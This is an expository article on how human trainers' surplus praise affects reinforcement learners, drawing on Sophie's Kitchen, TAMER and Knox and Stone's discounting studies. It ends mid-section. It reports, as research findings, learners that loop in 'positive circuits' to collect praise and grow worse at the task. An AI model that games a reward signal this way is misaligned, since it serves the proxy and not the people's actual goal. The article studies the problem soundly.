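# Motivational feedback in human evaluations of learning agents

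## What a reward means to a learning algorithm and to a person

Motivational feedback is praise that a person gives a learning machine to encourage it, regardless of how well it has just performed. It is a topic in interactive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a person (the trainer) watches a robot or software agent (the learner) attempt a task and sends it positive numbers for approval and negative numbers for disapproval. Most of the algorithms that learn from these numbers come from settings without a trainer, where a programmer fixes the scoring rule in advance and a positive number always marks a result to seek again. People seem to use positive numbers less strictly, and some of their praise looks more like encouragement than an assessment of what the learner just did.

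A simulated robot is learning to bake a cake. It has picked up the spoon, turned to the oven and stopped there, while the flour and eggs are still on the shelf. It can hold only one object at a time and the spoon has no use at the oven, so it will have to turn back before it can bake anything. The trainer sees this and presses "good" anyway, meaning something like "never mind, keep going". A child would probably understand it that way. The algorithm receives a positive number, credits it to the robot's last move, and from then on treats the spot in front of the oven as worth returning to.

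The scene is made up, but it takes place in the kitchen that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) built for *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, the study that raised the question of encouragement. The kitchen is small enough that we can see exactly what goes wrong.

### What the algorithm does with a number

A state is the learner's situation, described in as much detail as the algorithm uses. In the kitchen, a state consists of where the robot stands, where each of five objects is, and what condition the bowl and the tray are in, which gives roughly 10,000 states. A bad state is one that does not advance the task, or that the learner must undo before it can finish, such as standing at the oven with a spoon. An action is a move the learner can make. The robot can turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another, and it has between two and seven actions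 available in each state. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and at the start of training it is little more than guessing.

After each action, the learner receives a single number as its reward. The programmer can supply part of it. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis on the same kitchen, lists a reward of −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven, which also end the attempt, and −0.04 for any state short of the goal, to favour short recipes. The trainer supplies the rest with a mouse, choosing any value from −1 to +1. In the simplest arrangement, the algorithm adds the human reward Rʰ to the programmed reward R and learns from the total, which *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) writes as R′ = R + Rʰ.

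Human feedback is useful for training because writing a scoring rule for a complicated task is hard, and so is demonstrating the task, but many people who can do neither can still recognise good behaviour. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to match the athlete's performance.

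A reward-maximising algorithm looks past the next reward. It seeks the policy with the largest expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ is close to 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one.

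The kitchen's discount factor of 0.75 sharply reduces the value of distant rewards. The one complete recipe Thomaz prints takes 28 actions. If the finished cake earns a reward of +1, that reward is worth only 0.75^27, or about 0.0004, at the first move. A human reward of +0.5 for the first move counts in full, so it outweighs the cake by a factor of more than a thousand. Human rewards can therefore help a great deal with early moves, where the final reward has little effect, but careless ones can do damage for the same reason.

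### One update, worked through

The kitchen robot learns by Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the discounted sum the learner will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

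- s is the state the learner was in, and a is the action it took there.
- r is the reward that followed, including any human reward.
- s′ is the state in which the learner ended up, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry among the actions a′ available there. It stands in for all the rewards still to come.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, from 0 to 1. It sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

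The bracket is the size of the surprise: what the learner got, plus what it can now expect, minus what it had expected before.

Back to the spoon. Let every entry in the table be zero, as at the start of training, and let the learning rate be 0.3, the value Thomaz and colleagues used. The robot, at the shelf with the spoon in its hand, turns to the oven, and the trainer sends an encouraging +0.5. The new entry for "turn to the oven" is 0 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.15. (The kitchen's own charge of 0.04 would trim this to 0.138.)

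Every other action in that state still has an entry of zero. The robot picks at random among the actions whose entries lie within a small margin of the highest, so unless that margin is wider than 0.15, it will turn to the oven again the next time it stands at the shelf with the spoon. Thomaz's printed version of the algorithm instead picks actions at random, weighted by their entries, which makes turning to the oven more likely but not certain. Either way, the untried actions, including useful ones, are less likely to be chosen than the oven only because nobody has praised them yet.

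The effect then spreads to earlier actions. The next time the robot picks up the spoon, it arrives in a state whose best entry is now 0.15. Ignoring the penalty of 0.04, the entry for picking up the spoon rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.15, or about 0.034, without further praise. After enough repetitions, the table contains a trail of slightly raised numbers leading to the oven. The algorithm has no separate list of good states; it records a state as worth returning to by raising the entries for actions that lead there.

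The effect of a single misplaced click wears off if the trainer stays silent afterwards. The 0.04 penalty lowers the entry from 0.138 to 0.085 after one more trip to the oven, then to 0.047, 0.021 and 0.003, and below zero after the fifth. The robot therefore wastes five trips because of one encouraging click, assuming it always takes the action with the highest entry and nothing else in the table changes. The problem grows if the trainer keeps encouraging the robot, because each new +0.5 reverses the decline. A learner that finds a loop of states whose human rewards sum to more than zero (a positive circuit) gains by repeating it instead of baking.

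### What the person may have meant

Q-learning worked as designed when it treated +0.5 as evidence about the value of an action, the only kind of message its update can use. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that people with a single channel use it to send at least three kinds of message, and the kitchen includes a clear example of each.

A trainer can use reward to evaluate the robot. For example, the robot stirs flour and eggs in the bowl with the spoon, and the trainer sends +0.5 to mean "that was good". The trainer is rating how good a past action or the present state is for the task, and the learning algorithm's update handles this kind of feedback well.

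Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which informs the learner about future actions, from feedback, which informs it about past ones. In an example of guidance, the robot faces the shelf, where the bowl sits empty, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +0.5. The trainer means "take the bowl next", since every attempt starts with the empty bowl on the shelf and the robot has achieved nothing with it yet. The kitchen software logged which object the trainer had clicked, but its learning algorithm ignored the object and credited the number to the whole state and the last action. If the robot had just put down the spoon, the algorithm credited that action, even though the trainer was referring to the bowl.

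A motivational reward praises the learner or its effort, even though the trainer may know that the last move was useless. Thomaz and colleagues give the example "Doing good Sophie!", where Sophie is the robot's name. Of the three readings, motivation is the hardest for an observer to establish. A click on an empty bowl shows that the trainer meant guidance, but an encouraging click looks just like a mistaken or generous grade. Thomaz and colleagues propose encouragement only as a hypothesis.

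People presumably encourage a learning agent because they do not see it as a table of numbers. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake and asked them to think aloud. The observers spoke of what the agent wanted, remembered and had realised; one explained that it had memorised which tiles to avoid. The interviewers had invited some of this language by asking what was going on in the agent's brain, and the agent on the screen looked like a little person. A follow-up with 34 participants replaced the figure with household robots and asked directly about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, so it was better suited to adding detail to those categories than to testing whether people use them unprompted. Participants could not send rewards in either study. However, a person who thinks a learner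 wants and realises things has a reason to encourage it, and little reason to think that the encouragement might teach it an unintended behaviour, such as standing by the oven.

### Why the number alone cannot settle it

Suppose a human reward is the sum of a grade, a hint and some encouragement, and the algorithm receives only the total. A total of +0.5 could be a grade of +0.5 alone, or a grade of −0.3 plus +0.8 of encouragement. In the second case the algorithm should learn to avoid the action, but the update moves the entry to 0.15 in both cases. The algorithm cannot recover the parts from the total alone, because infinitely many combinations add up to it.

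Context can help, up to a point. An algorithm could use the timing of the reward, how often this trainer praises, or whether praise tends to follow a run of failures. The most useful context would be whether the learner is in a bad state, but that is much of what it needs to learn from the trainer. A learner that already had this information could discount praise given in a bad state, but it would hardly need the praise.

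Mixed messages also make the signal inconsistent, since the same move may earn praise when the learner is doing badly and silence when it is doing well. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues (2011) in which trainers sent +0.5 or −0.5 and the algorithm used these numbers as its reward. The learner found useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not. The experiment did not study encouragement, so it is only indirect evidence here, but encouragement can easily make a well-meaning trainer inconsistent.

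A person's reward can have more than these three meanings. Even trainers who grade honestly may use a different scale from the algorithm's. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that trainers tend to reward improvement on what the learner could already do, which is mathematically different from the reward in the formulas above. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that feedback can express general preferences, set limits on what help is acceptable, or correct a mistaken guess about the person's goal, and it warns against treating these signals as interchangeable.

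### Two places to intervene

Remedies can change the algorithm, the interface, or both. Changing the algorithm alters how the learner interprets feedback, while changing the interface alters what feedback the trainer can send, what the trainer hears about the learner beforehand, or what the trainer sees the learner do.

Designers can make an algorithm use human feedback in many ways. Najar and Chetouani list four points where a human signal can enter: the reward, the value estimates, the policy, or the learner's next decision. Setting the discount factor to zero for human feedback, for example, would stop the praise at the oven from being credited back to the spoon, although turning to the oven would still gain its 0.15. Interfaces also vary. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found systems that take feedback through mouse clicks, voice commands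 and facial expressions.

Instructions are also part of the interface, and they show how the two families overlap. Zhang and colleagues report that Cederborg and colleagues (2015) changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the learner would interpret it, and that the learner did well only if its algorithm interpreted silence to match. An encouragement button also involves both families. It lets the trainer encourage the learner, but someone still has to decide whether the algorithm uses that encouragement in its update, and how.

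## Sophie's Kitchen, the study that raised the question of encouragement

Other groups had already let people train robots and game characters by controlling the reward, and most had treated a person's reward signal like any other from the environment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal doubted that this was a safe assumption. They gave untrained people a learner, a goal and a reward slider, and recorded what they did. The surplus of praise, which they had not set out to study, was one of three findings and the one they could explain least well.

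### What the trainers saw and read

The team recruited 18 people from the MIT campus by email. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The group therefore probably included both near-novices and people who understood well how rewards affect a Q-learning robot. Thomaz and colleagues do not split the results on praise by experience. A split would have been useful, because a bias found only among novices would look more like a social habit.

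Each participant saw a picture of a kitchen with the robot, Sophie, in the middle. They knew the basic recipe, which was to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie was not given the recipe and began by guessing. Participants could not steer the robot and could only send it positive or negative messages. To do this, they pressed the mouse button, dragged up to make the message greener and more positive or down to make it redder and more negative, and released the button to send it. Clicking on an object attached the message to that object. The simulation kept running while they chose.

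The written instructions, which Thomaz reprints in her thesis, told participants that Sophie has "a mind of its own" and that "she sees the color and size of the message". People treated the robot socially, and Thomaz and colleagues rightly stress that nobody had designed its behaviour to bring this out. But the instructions had already introduced it as if it were a person.

Participants also read that Sophie would automatically receive a negative message after a disaster, such as putting the spoon in the oven, and a positive one after finishing a cake. An untrained robot presumably causes disasters much more often than it finishes a cake, so early in a session trainers could leave some of the most obvious negative feedback to the software. This could be one reason for a shortage of negative human rewards.

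People trained the robot for as long as they liked, which Thomaz expected to take 20 to 40 minutes. An experimenter then tested the robot on its own, and the participant's pay depended on the result, which gave trainers a reason to send whatever they thought would teach it best. The 2006 paper gives the pay as $5 to $10, while the consent form lists $5 plus up to $10 more. Seventeen of the 18 participants succeeded. A software error interrupted four people on the first day, so some analyses cover only the 13 who finished the task, but those of overall reward behaviour include everyone.

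### The surplus of praise and the first-quarter check

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues initially thought this was because nearly all the robots learned to bake a cake, which would have given even a strict trainer plenty to approve of by the end. They then looked only at the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, and found that most participants were already sending more positive rewards than negative ones.

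An invented example shows why this check matters. Suppose a trainer grades every move honestly, and the share of good moves is 30% in the first quarter of the session, then 65%, 90% and 95% in the later quarters. If each quarter has the same number of moves, 70% of the trainer's rewards will be positive over the whole session, almost exactly what the study found, but only 30% will be positive in the first quarter. Rewards from the first quarter might therefore help distinguish an honest trainer from a generous one when the total cannot.

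It doesn't do so cleanly, because "behaving correctly" doesn't mean the same for a single move as for the whole task. At the start, Sophie faces a shelf with five objects and has seven possible moves: picking up any one of the objects, turning left, or turning right. The cake eventually needs all five objects, so a trainer could reasonably think that picking up the bowl, the flour or the eggs is a decent start. An untrained robot will make moves like these fairly often by chance.

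To show that trainers were being generous, someone would have to score each move independently, for example by whether it brought the cake closer to being finished, and compare that score with the trainer's reward. The software logged every state, action and human reward, so the data for this existed. For the first quarter, however, Thomaz and colleagues published just two bars per person, one for the number of negative rewards and one for the number of positive rewards. The study doesn't count the rewards given in bad states, so readers have to infer them from the surplus of positive rewards.

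The surplus of positive rewards also depends on how we interpret actions that received no reward. Over a whole session, trainers sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action. For every 100 actions, that makes about 54 positive rewards, 23 negative ones and, if nobody rewarded the same action twice, 23 actions without any reward. Peng, Loftin and colleagues point out in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* that trainers may withhold a reward to signal failure. If every silence had meant disapproval, there would have been 54 approvals against 46 disapprovals, and most of the surplus would disappear. This calculation is rough because it multiplies two averages, and some silences must have meant "fine, carry on" or that the trainer was too slow with the mouse. Still, the headline figure leaves out nearly a quarter of the robot's actions, and we do not know what trainers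 thought of them.

Counting messages also ignores their size. The slider let trainers give faint praise and heavy blame, and the two would have cancelled out if the average negative reward had been 2.3 times as large as the average positive one. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of spoken feedback, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports that 14 trainers gave significantly more positive than negative feedback overall, but made more use of loudness, pitch and energy when the feedback was negative. Only five of the 14 individually showed a significant surplus of praise. The group test pooled everyone's feedback, so a few trainers who gave a lot of mostly positive feedback could have produced much of the result. The bias toward praise therefore also appears outside Sophie's Kitchen, but it may be far from universal.

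### Encouragement, or scolding that seemed to fail

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. The better-known one is that people teach as they naturally would and treat the robot as a social being that needs motivation. They may feel bad about sending negative rewards, or they may think a teacher should motivate as well as instruct.

Feeling bad about punishing is different from wanting to encourage, but both can produce the same percentage of positive rewards. Suppose a trainer's honest grades would be 30 positive and 30 negative. If she withholds 17 of the negative ones, about 70% of the rewards she sends are positive. The share is the same if she sends all 60 and adds 39 encouraging rewards. Only the second case is motivational feedback, and it teaches the robot to return to bad states, whereas the first just gives the algorithm fewer warnings.

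The other explanation is that trainers gave up on negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. That impression follows from how Q-learning works. If the trainer scolds the robot for turning from the shelf to the oven with the spoon, the algorithm lowers the value it stores for that turn, but it doesn't use that value again until the robot is back at the shelf in the same state. The values for actions at the oven haven't changed, so the robot's next move is the same as it would have been without the scolding.

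Praise has no immediate effect on Sophie either, but people are less likely to notice. A learner is supposed to carry on after hearing "good", so Sophie seems to be obeying when she does. She also carries on after hearing "no", when a learner is supposed to stop or go back, and this makes her look defiant.

The study gives fairly good evidence that these trainers abandoned signals that had no visible effect. Many of them tried clicking on particular objects early in training and later stopped, and in interviews many reported that object rewards "did not seem to be working". The algorithm did in fact ignore the object. In an early write-up of the experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal suggested that people may drop negative rewards for the same reason. The data offer no comparable support for the encouragement explanation.

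A trainer has to send some negative rewards and watch them fail before giving up on them, so frustration can't have caused a bias that was there in the first handful of rewards. It becomes quite plausible if the bias grew over the first few minutes. The first-quarter check can't distinguish these cases, because a quarter of a 20-to-40-minute session is five to ten minutes, which is long enough for either. Thomaz and her colleagues later built a robot that visibly undoes its last action after a negative reward, which is a more direct test of whether frustration caused the bias.

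The interviews are the study's closest thing to evidence about motives. After the game, an experimenter talked casually with each participant, inviting comments without asking particular questions. Thomaz and colleagues write that "a number of participants" believed the agent would learn better from positive feedback. In the early write-up, Thomaz and Breazeal wrote "a few participants", and neither account gives a figure.

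These people were expressing a theory of teaching. Someone can believe that praise teaches better than blame and still give it only for good moves, without meaning to encourage anyone. Thomaz and colleagues do not report anyone saying that they had praised Sophie after a useless move to keep her going, but this means little because nobody asked. The questionnaire had 18 items, on matters such as whether the robot was responsive and whether it seemed to understand the participant's intentions, but none on why people had praised it. The item on responsiveness could have been useful, because trainers who found the robot unresponsive should have sent fewer negative rewards if frustration was the cause. The 2006 paper does not report whether they did.

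This evidence supports only a tentative claim, and the researchers mostly worded theirs that way. In the abstract they write that people are "possibly using the signal as a motivational channel". In the abstract of a companion paper, *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal write that people "may also use it" this way, and in her thesis Thomaz calls encouragement "a plausible hypothesis". Thomaz and colleagues are less careful in the discussion in the 2006 paper, where they list motivation beside feedback and guidance as something they "find" people communicating.

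### How much of the praise was guidance?

The evidence for guidance is much stronger, because the study could test for it. If a trainer clicks on an object to grade what the robot has just done, the object should be the one the robot last used. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the object rewards were given to the last object used.

Thomaz and colleagues then looked for rewards that could hardly be grades for past actions. A reward for the flour on the shelf might be praise for tidying up, since some participants had the robot put things away after use. The researchers therefore counted only rewards for the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf, when the trainer was almost certainly referring to the robot's next move. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such a reward at least once, and for well over half, these made up a substantial share of their bowl and tray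 rewards.

These clicks can be mistaken for encouragement because the two look identical in a plain list of numbers. If a click follows a wasted trip with the spoon, anyone who sees only the last action and the reward will find praise for a useless move and may conclude that the trainer felt sorry for the robot.

Guidance also probably leans positive by its nature. With five objects on the shelf, a trainer can point to the right one with a single click, while ruling out the wrong ones takes several. Some participants did use object rewards to mark things the robot should avoid, so the lean is not complete. But take the extreme case, in which all guidance is positive and all other feedback is evenly split. If g is the share of rewards that are guidance, then

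g + (1 − g)/2 = 0.698

which gives g ≈ 0.40. Guidance would have to make up about two fifths of all rewards to produce the whole surplus without any encouragement.

That seems high for a complete session, given how much people varied in their use of object rewards and how many stopped using them. It is more plausible for the first quarter, when people were still trying them out. Restricting the data to the first quarter removes the robot's competence as an explanation, but it also selects the period when guidance was probably most common. Recounting the first quarter without object rewards would help, although a trainer can also reward the move they hope to see next without clicking on a particular object.

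So we cannot tell how many of the apparent rewards to bad states were guidance. Some must have been, since 15 people rewarded something Sophie had not done yet, and in the first quarter guidance could account for a large part of the surplus.

### More rewards as the robot improved

In Sophie's Kitchen, the ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training. It averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and by the third quarter many participants were giving about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected trainers to tire of giving rewards. Isbell and colleagues had seen this happen with Cobot, an agent that learned from users of an online chat room.

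In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though the robot showed no immediate response. Many described Sophie as a "stage" learner that improved in sudden jumps. This is a good description of how Q-learning looks from the outside, because the robot explores more or less at random during an attempt and the benefit appears only after it restarts and meets the same states again.

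A trainer who praises mainly to console a struggling learner should praise most at the beginning and ease off as the learner improves. Total feedback rose instead, which is mild evidence against consolation as the main motive. The evidence is only mild because the ratio combines positive and negative rewards, so consolation could have shrunk while well-earned approval grew. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the frustration explanation, since trainers who stop giving negative rewards should send fewer messages in total unless they replace them with praise. Once people had decided that Sophie was listening, they also had less reason to withhold negative rewards. The encouragement that Thomaz and colleagues describe most confidently went from the robot to the people, who "were encouraged by the learning progress" and rewarded more.

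### Trainers with nobody to encourage

Everyone in the kitchen study trained the same robot under the same instructions, so the study could measure a surplus of praise but could not show what would make it grow or shrink. One obvious experiment is to take away the learner. If people praise to encourage, they should stop when they think nobody can benefit.

Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment for a different purpose in *How humans teach agents*. They suspected that people who know they are teaching give less feedback once the learner does reasonably well, and they wondered whether trainers would have to be fooled into giving steady feedback. Students at the University of Texas at Austin watched a program play Tetris, in which falling pieces have to form complete lines. One key gave positive feedback on the last piece and another gave negative feedback. Repeated presses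 made the feedback stronger, up to 4 in either direction. The program used TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's reward for each possible move and makes the move with the highest prediction. Unlike Q-learning, it does not add up future rewards.

The program learned from all 57 students, but only 27 knew this. The other 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. Knox and colleagues divided training into nine blocks of 80 moves and compared how often each group gave feedback. After each block, they also froze a copy of what the program had learned and had it play 20 games.

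The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback (p > 0.60) or in how well the resulting programs played (p > 0.33). A non-significant result can mean that the sample was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The feedback data were 4.67 times as likely if the groups gave feedback equally often as under a standard spread of possible differences. The same comparison for how well the programs played gave a factor of 4.28. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence.

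Peng and colleagues later summarised this as little difference in feedback whether trainers "think that the agent can learn" or believe they are critiquing a fixed performance. That wording makes the experiment sound like stronger evidence against encouragement than it was. The critics knew the agent was learning, but not that it was learning from them. The two groups were similar in how often they gave feedback and how well the agent learned to play, but Knox and colleagues did not compare their balance of praise and blame.

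Knox and colleagues compared the number of feedback messages and the program's play, but neither is a good measure of encouragement. A trainer who sends +1 instead of −1 after a bad move reverses the message without changing the count. Play might not change either. If a trainer adds the same amount of encouragement to every grade, TAMER's predictions all rise together and stay in roughly the same order, so the program makes roughly the same moves. Knox and colleagues leave open the possibility that trainers' feedback did differ and that the program could handle the difference.

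In every condition, the average amount of positive reward per move was greater than the average amount of negative reward. This measure includes the strength of each message, so at least for Tetris, trainers were not making up for sending fewer negative rewards by making them stronger. Even the students who thought they were watching a recording, and that the player could not hear them, gave more praise than blame. A surplus of praise is therefore not enough to show that someone is trying to motivate a learner.

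The most important argument in defense of the encouragement explanation is that the surplus of positive feedback in Tetris may have been deserved. Knox and colleagues report totals for whole sessions, without a first-quarter check like the one in the kitchen study, and many of their programs became good players. In a follow-up experiment with 79 people, 47 of the programs were clearing more than 100 lines a game by the ninth block, while 23 cleared at most one. Accurate feedback on a program that clears 100 lines will be mostly positive. Good play could therefore explain the Tetris surplus even if encouragement partly explains the one in the kitchen.

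The instructions also differed. The Tetris students learned which key to press if the program "has made a [good/bad] move", so they were being asked to grade. The Sophie's Kitchen trainers learned only how to send a positive or a negative message. People asked to grade may not encourage even a learner they believe is listening, and if so, removing the listener would not change their feedback.

In the follow-up experiment, Knox and colleagues had some Tetris programs deliberately choose worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all participants, this did not significantly change the amount of feedback. Among participants who had trained their programs well, those whose programs sometimes played worse on purpose gave feedback somewhat more often than those whose programs always played their best (p < 0.1, with groups of 10 and 16). So while trainers in Sophie's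 Kitchen sent more rewards as the robot improved, some Tetris trainers may have sent more feedback when the program got worse. Extra feedback after bad play could be encouragement or complaint, and Knox and colleagues do not report which.

The defender could also argue that encouragement is a habit. People shout at footballers on television, who can't hear them, and a student watching a program struggle with Tetris might press the positive key for the same reason. That may well be true, but it replaces the claim that trainers praise to help the learner with a claim that they praise by reflex. If people encourage learners just as readily when those learners can't benefit, removing the listener no longer tests whether praise is encouragement. A better defence would compare praise after bad moves only, between students who believed they were teaching and students who believed they were watching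 a recording. Knox and colleagues collected the rewards and moves needed for this comparison.

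## How surplus praise traps a reward-maximising learner

Surplus praise can do harm whatever trainers intend by it. The amount of harm depends largely on how far ahead the learner looks, and is smallest when the learner doesn't look ahead at all.

### TAMER, a learner that counts only the next reward

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the method behind the Tetris programs that students trained or critiqued. A programmed reward for a finished cake arrives late, and the learner has to work out which earlier moves earned it. But a person who watches the robot carry a spoon to the oven can see at once that the trip will cause a delay later. She already takes the consequences into account when she reacts, so TAMER treats her reaction as a complete assessment of the move and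 adds no estimate of future reward.

The method repeats three steps:

1. A signal h arrives from the trainer. TAMER credits it to the moves she could have been reacting to, on the assumption that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds.
2. TAMER compares h with Ĥ(s, a), the reward it had predicted for action a in state s, and shifts the prediction part of the way towards h.
3. In the next state, TAMER takes the action with the highest prediction.

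Q-learning with a discount factor of zero would do much the same. The 2009 version skips the second step when the trainer is silent, because she may have stopped paying attention.

The method learns quickly. Nine people used it to train Tetris programs, which cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. A standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone ran themselves cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but learn nothing useful in the first hundred games or more.

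A trainer who is equally generous about every action does TAMER little harm, but one who never punishes is a problem. TAMER has no separate mechanism for trying new actions, so it relies on the trainer to punish a bad action until its predicted reward falls below that of an alternative. While the predictions for the other actions are still zero, praise for turning to the oven with the spoon makes the robot repeat that action, much as it does in Q-learning.

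Something like this may have happened in Tetris. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked again at the 27 students who had knowingly trained a program. Eight of the programs cleared fewer than ten lines a game, yet all eight trainers had given more praise than blame. This weakens the suggestion that the surplus praise in Tetris was simply deserved, though a move can be sensible even in a hopeless game. Indiscriminate praise may be why these programs played so badly.

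### Positive circuits

A learner that also counts future rewards can get stuck in a positive circuit, a loop whose human rewards sum to more than zero, because each lap adds to the learner's total. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the attempt and so stops the reward.

Suppose a robot can either wander round a loop, where the trainer gives it an average of 0.3 per step, or take a four-step path to the goal, where she gives it 0.5 per step. Her grades are in the right order, because every step towards the goal earns more than a step round the loop. For simplicity, let each loop step pay exactly 0.3. With a discount factor γ below 1, the two choices are worth

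loop = 0.3 / (1 − γ)

path = 0.5 (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = 0.5 (1 − γ⁴) / (1 − γ)

The loop is worth more when 0.3 > 0.5 (1 − γ⁴), which means γ⁴ > 0.4, or γ above about 0.80.

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 1.72 |
| 0.99 | 30.00 | 1.97 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.00 |

At 0.99, the robot that maximises reward will circle for ever rather than go to the goal after a few laps, because the comparison between circling again and going to the goal has the same result on every lap.

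A bigger reward at the goal is of limited help. To make the path worth 30 at a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer would have to give about 29.4 for the last step, nearly a hundred times what she gives for a step of wandering, and at a discount factor of 1 no finite reward would be enough.

Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. In their 2012 study of discounting, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all researchers who used human rewards had chosen lower values, though those researchers hadn't remarked on it. Sophie's Kitchen used 0.75, another project used 0.7, and TAMER uses 0. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. Knox and Stone suspected that the lower settings worked because of positive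 circuits.

### Subtracting a constant

If trainers are too generous, the obvious fix is to subtract a constant c from every reward. Whether this changes anything depends on whether the task ends.

In a continuing task, every policy collects rewards for ever, so subtracting c from every reward lowers every total by the same c / (1 − γ) and the best policy stays the best. For the same reason, a uniform surplus of praise does no harm there even without the subtraction.

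In an episodic task, the subtraction takes c from the learner's reward at every step of the attempt. At a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers the value of the loop by 100c and that of the four-step path by only 3.94c. The path becomes worth more than the loop once c exceeds about 0.29. With c = 0.4, for example, the loop is worth −10 and the path +0.39, so the robot goes to the goal.

But there may also be a pit one step away that ends the attempt too, with the trainer sending −0.5 for falling in. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the path gives −0.5 per step and totals −1.97, while the pit gives −1.5, so the robot jumps into the pit. For this trainer and this path, subtracting any c between about 0.29 and 0.84 works. If the path has 19 steps, the range shrinks to 0.26 to 0.56. A designer who doesn't know in advance how the trainer will reward the robot cannot work out the range.

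A common way to speed up learning is to subtract a running average from the rewards. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) shows how to do this in episodic tasks without changing which behaviour earns the most reward. The method treats the end of an attempt as a state that lasts for ever and gives no reward, and subtracts the constant c there too, so every total falls by the same amount. Because the ranking of behaviours stays the same, the method cannot repair a bad reward function. The loop in the example would still lead by 30 to 1.97, with 100c subtracted from both totals.

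Making every human reward negative would also eliminate positive circuits. Knox and Stone rejected the idea because it works only if the designer knows that every possible ending is good. If the task includes a pit, a learner that receives only punishment has an incentive to fall in quickly, because that ends the punishment.

### Six experiments on how far the learner looks ahead

The 2014 article brings together six experiments. Two had already appeared in the 2012 study, and three more had appeared in Knox and Stone's 2013 paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

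| Task | Form | Discount factors | Trainers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, recorded feedback | episodic | 15 values from 0 to 1 | 19 |
| Grid world | episodic | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | 42 |
| Grid world | continuing | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | 107 |
| Grid world, updates near the learner | both | 0.99 | 59 |
| Mountain car, recorded feedback | continuing | 15 values from 0 to 1 | the same 19 |
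| Grid world with a pit | both | 0.99 | 59 |

In the mountain car task, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one of them. Nineteen people had already taught the car with TAMER. Knox and Stone used recordings of those sessions to build a fixed model of each person's rewards, then had a new learner maximise the modelled rewards at each discount factor. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

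At a discount factor of 1, the learner ended with the worst possible score under all 19 models, and at 0.99 it did so under 18 of them. Under every model, it collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the failing cars and saw each repeat roughly the same circuit. Many of the failing cars had driven well at first but got worse at the task as they learned to collect more praise.

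These trainers had taught a learner that considered only the next reward, and they might have treated a more far-sighted one differently. The grid-world experiments therefore used live trainers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They taught a robot called Kermitbot to find water in a 30-square maze whose shortest route takes 19 moves. One key sent +1 and another −1, and pressing repeatedly made the signal stronger. Trainers were asked to give "reward and punishment" and chose their own strategy. The best half of the trainers earned 25% more.

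The robot ran VI-TAMER, which adds planning to TAMER. TAMER still predicts the trainer's reward R̂(s, a) for each move. A standard procedure called value iteration then works out how much reward the robot can expect from each square onwards:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the square that the move leads to. The program recalculated all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so the robot acted almost perfectly on whatever the trainer had taught it so far. If it failed, the cause was almost entirely what it was maximising.

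#### When reaching the water ended the attempt

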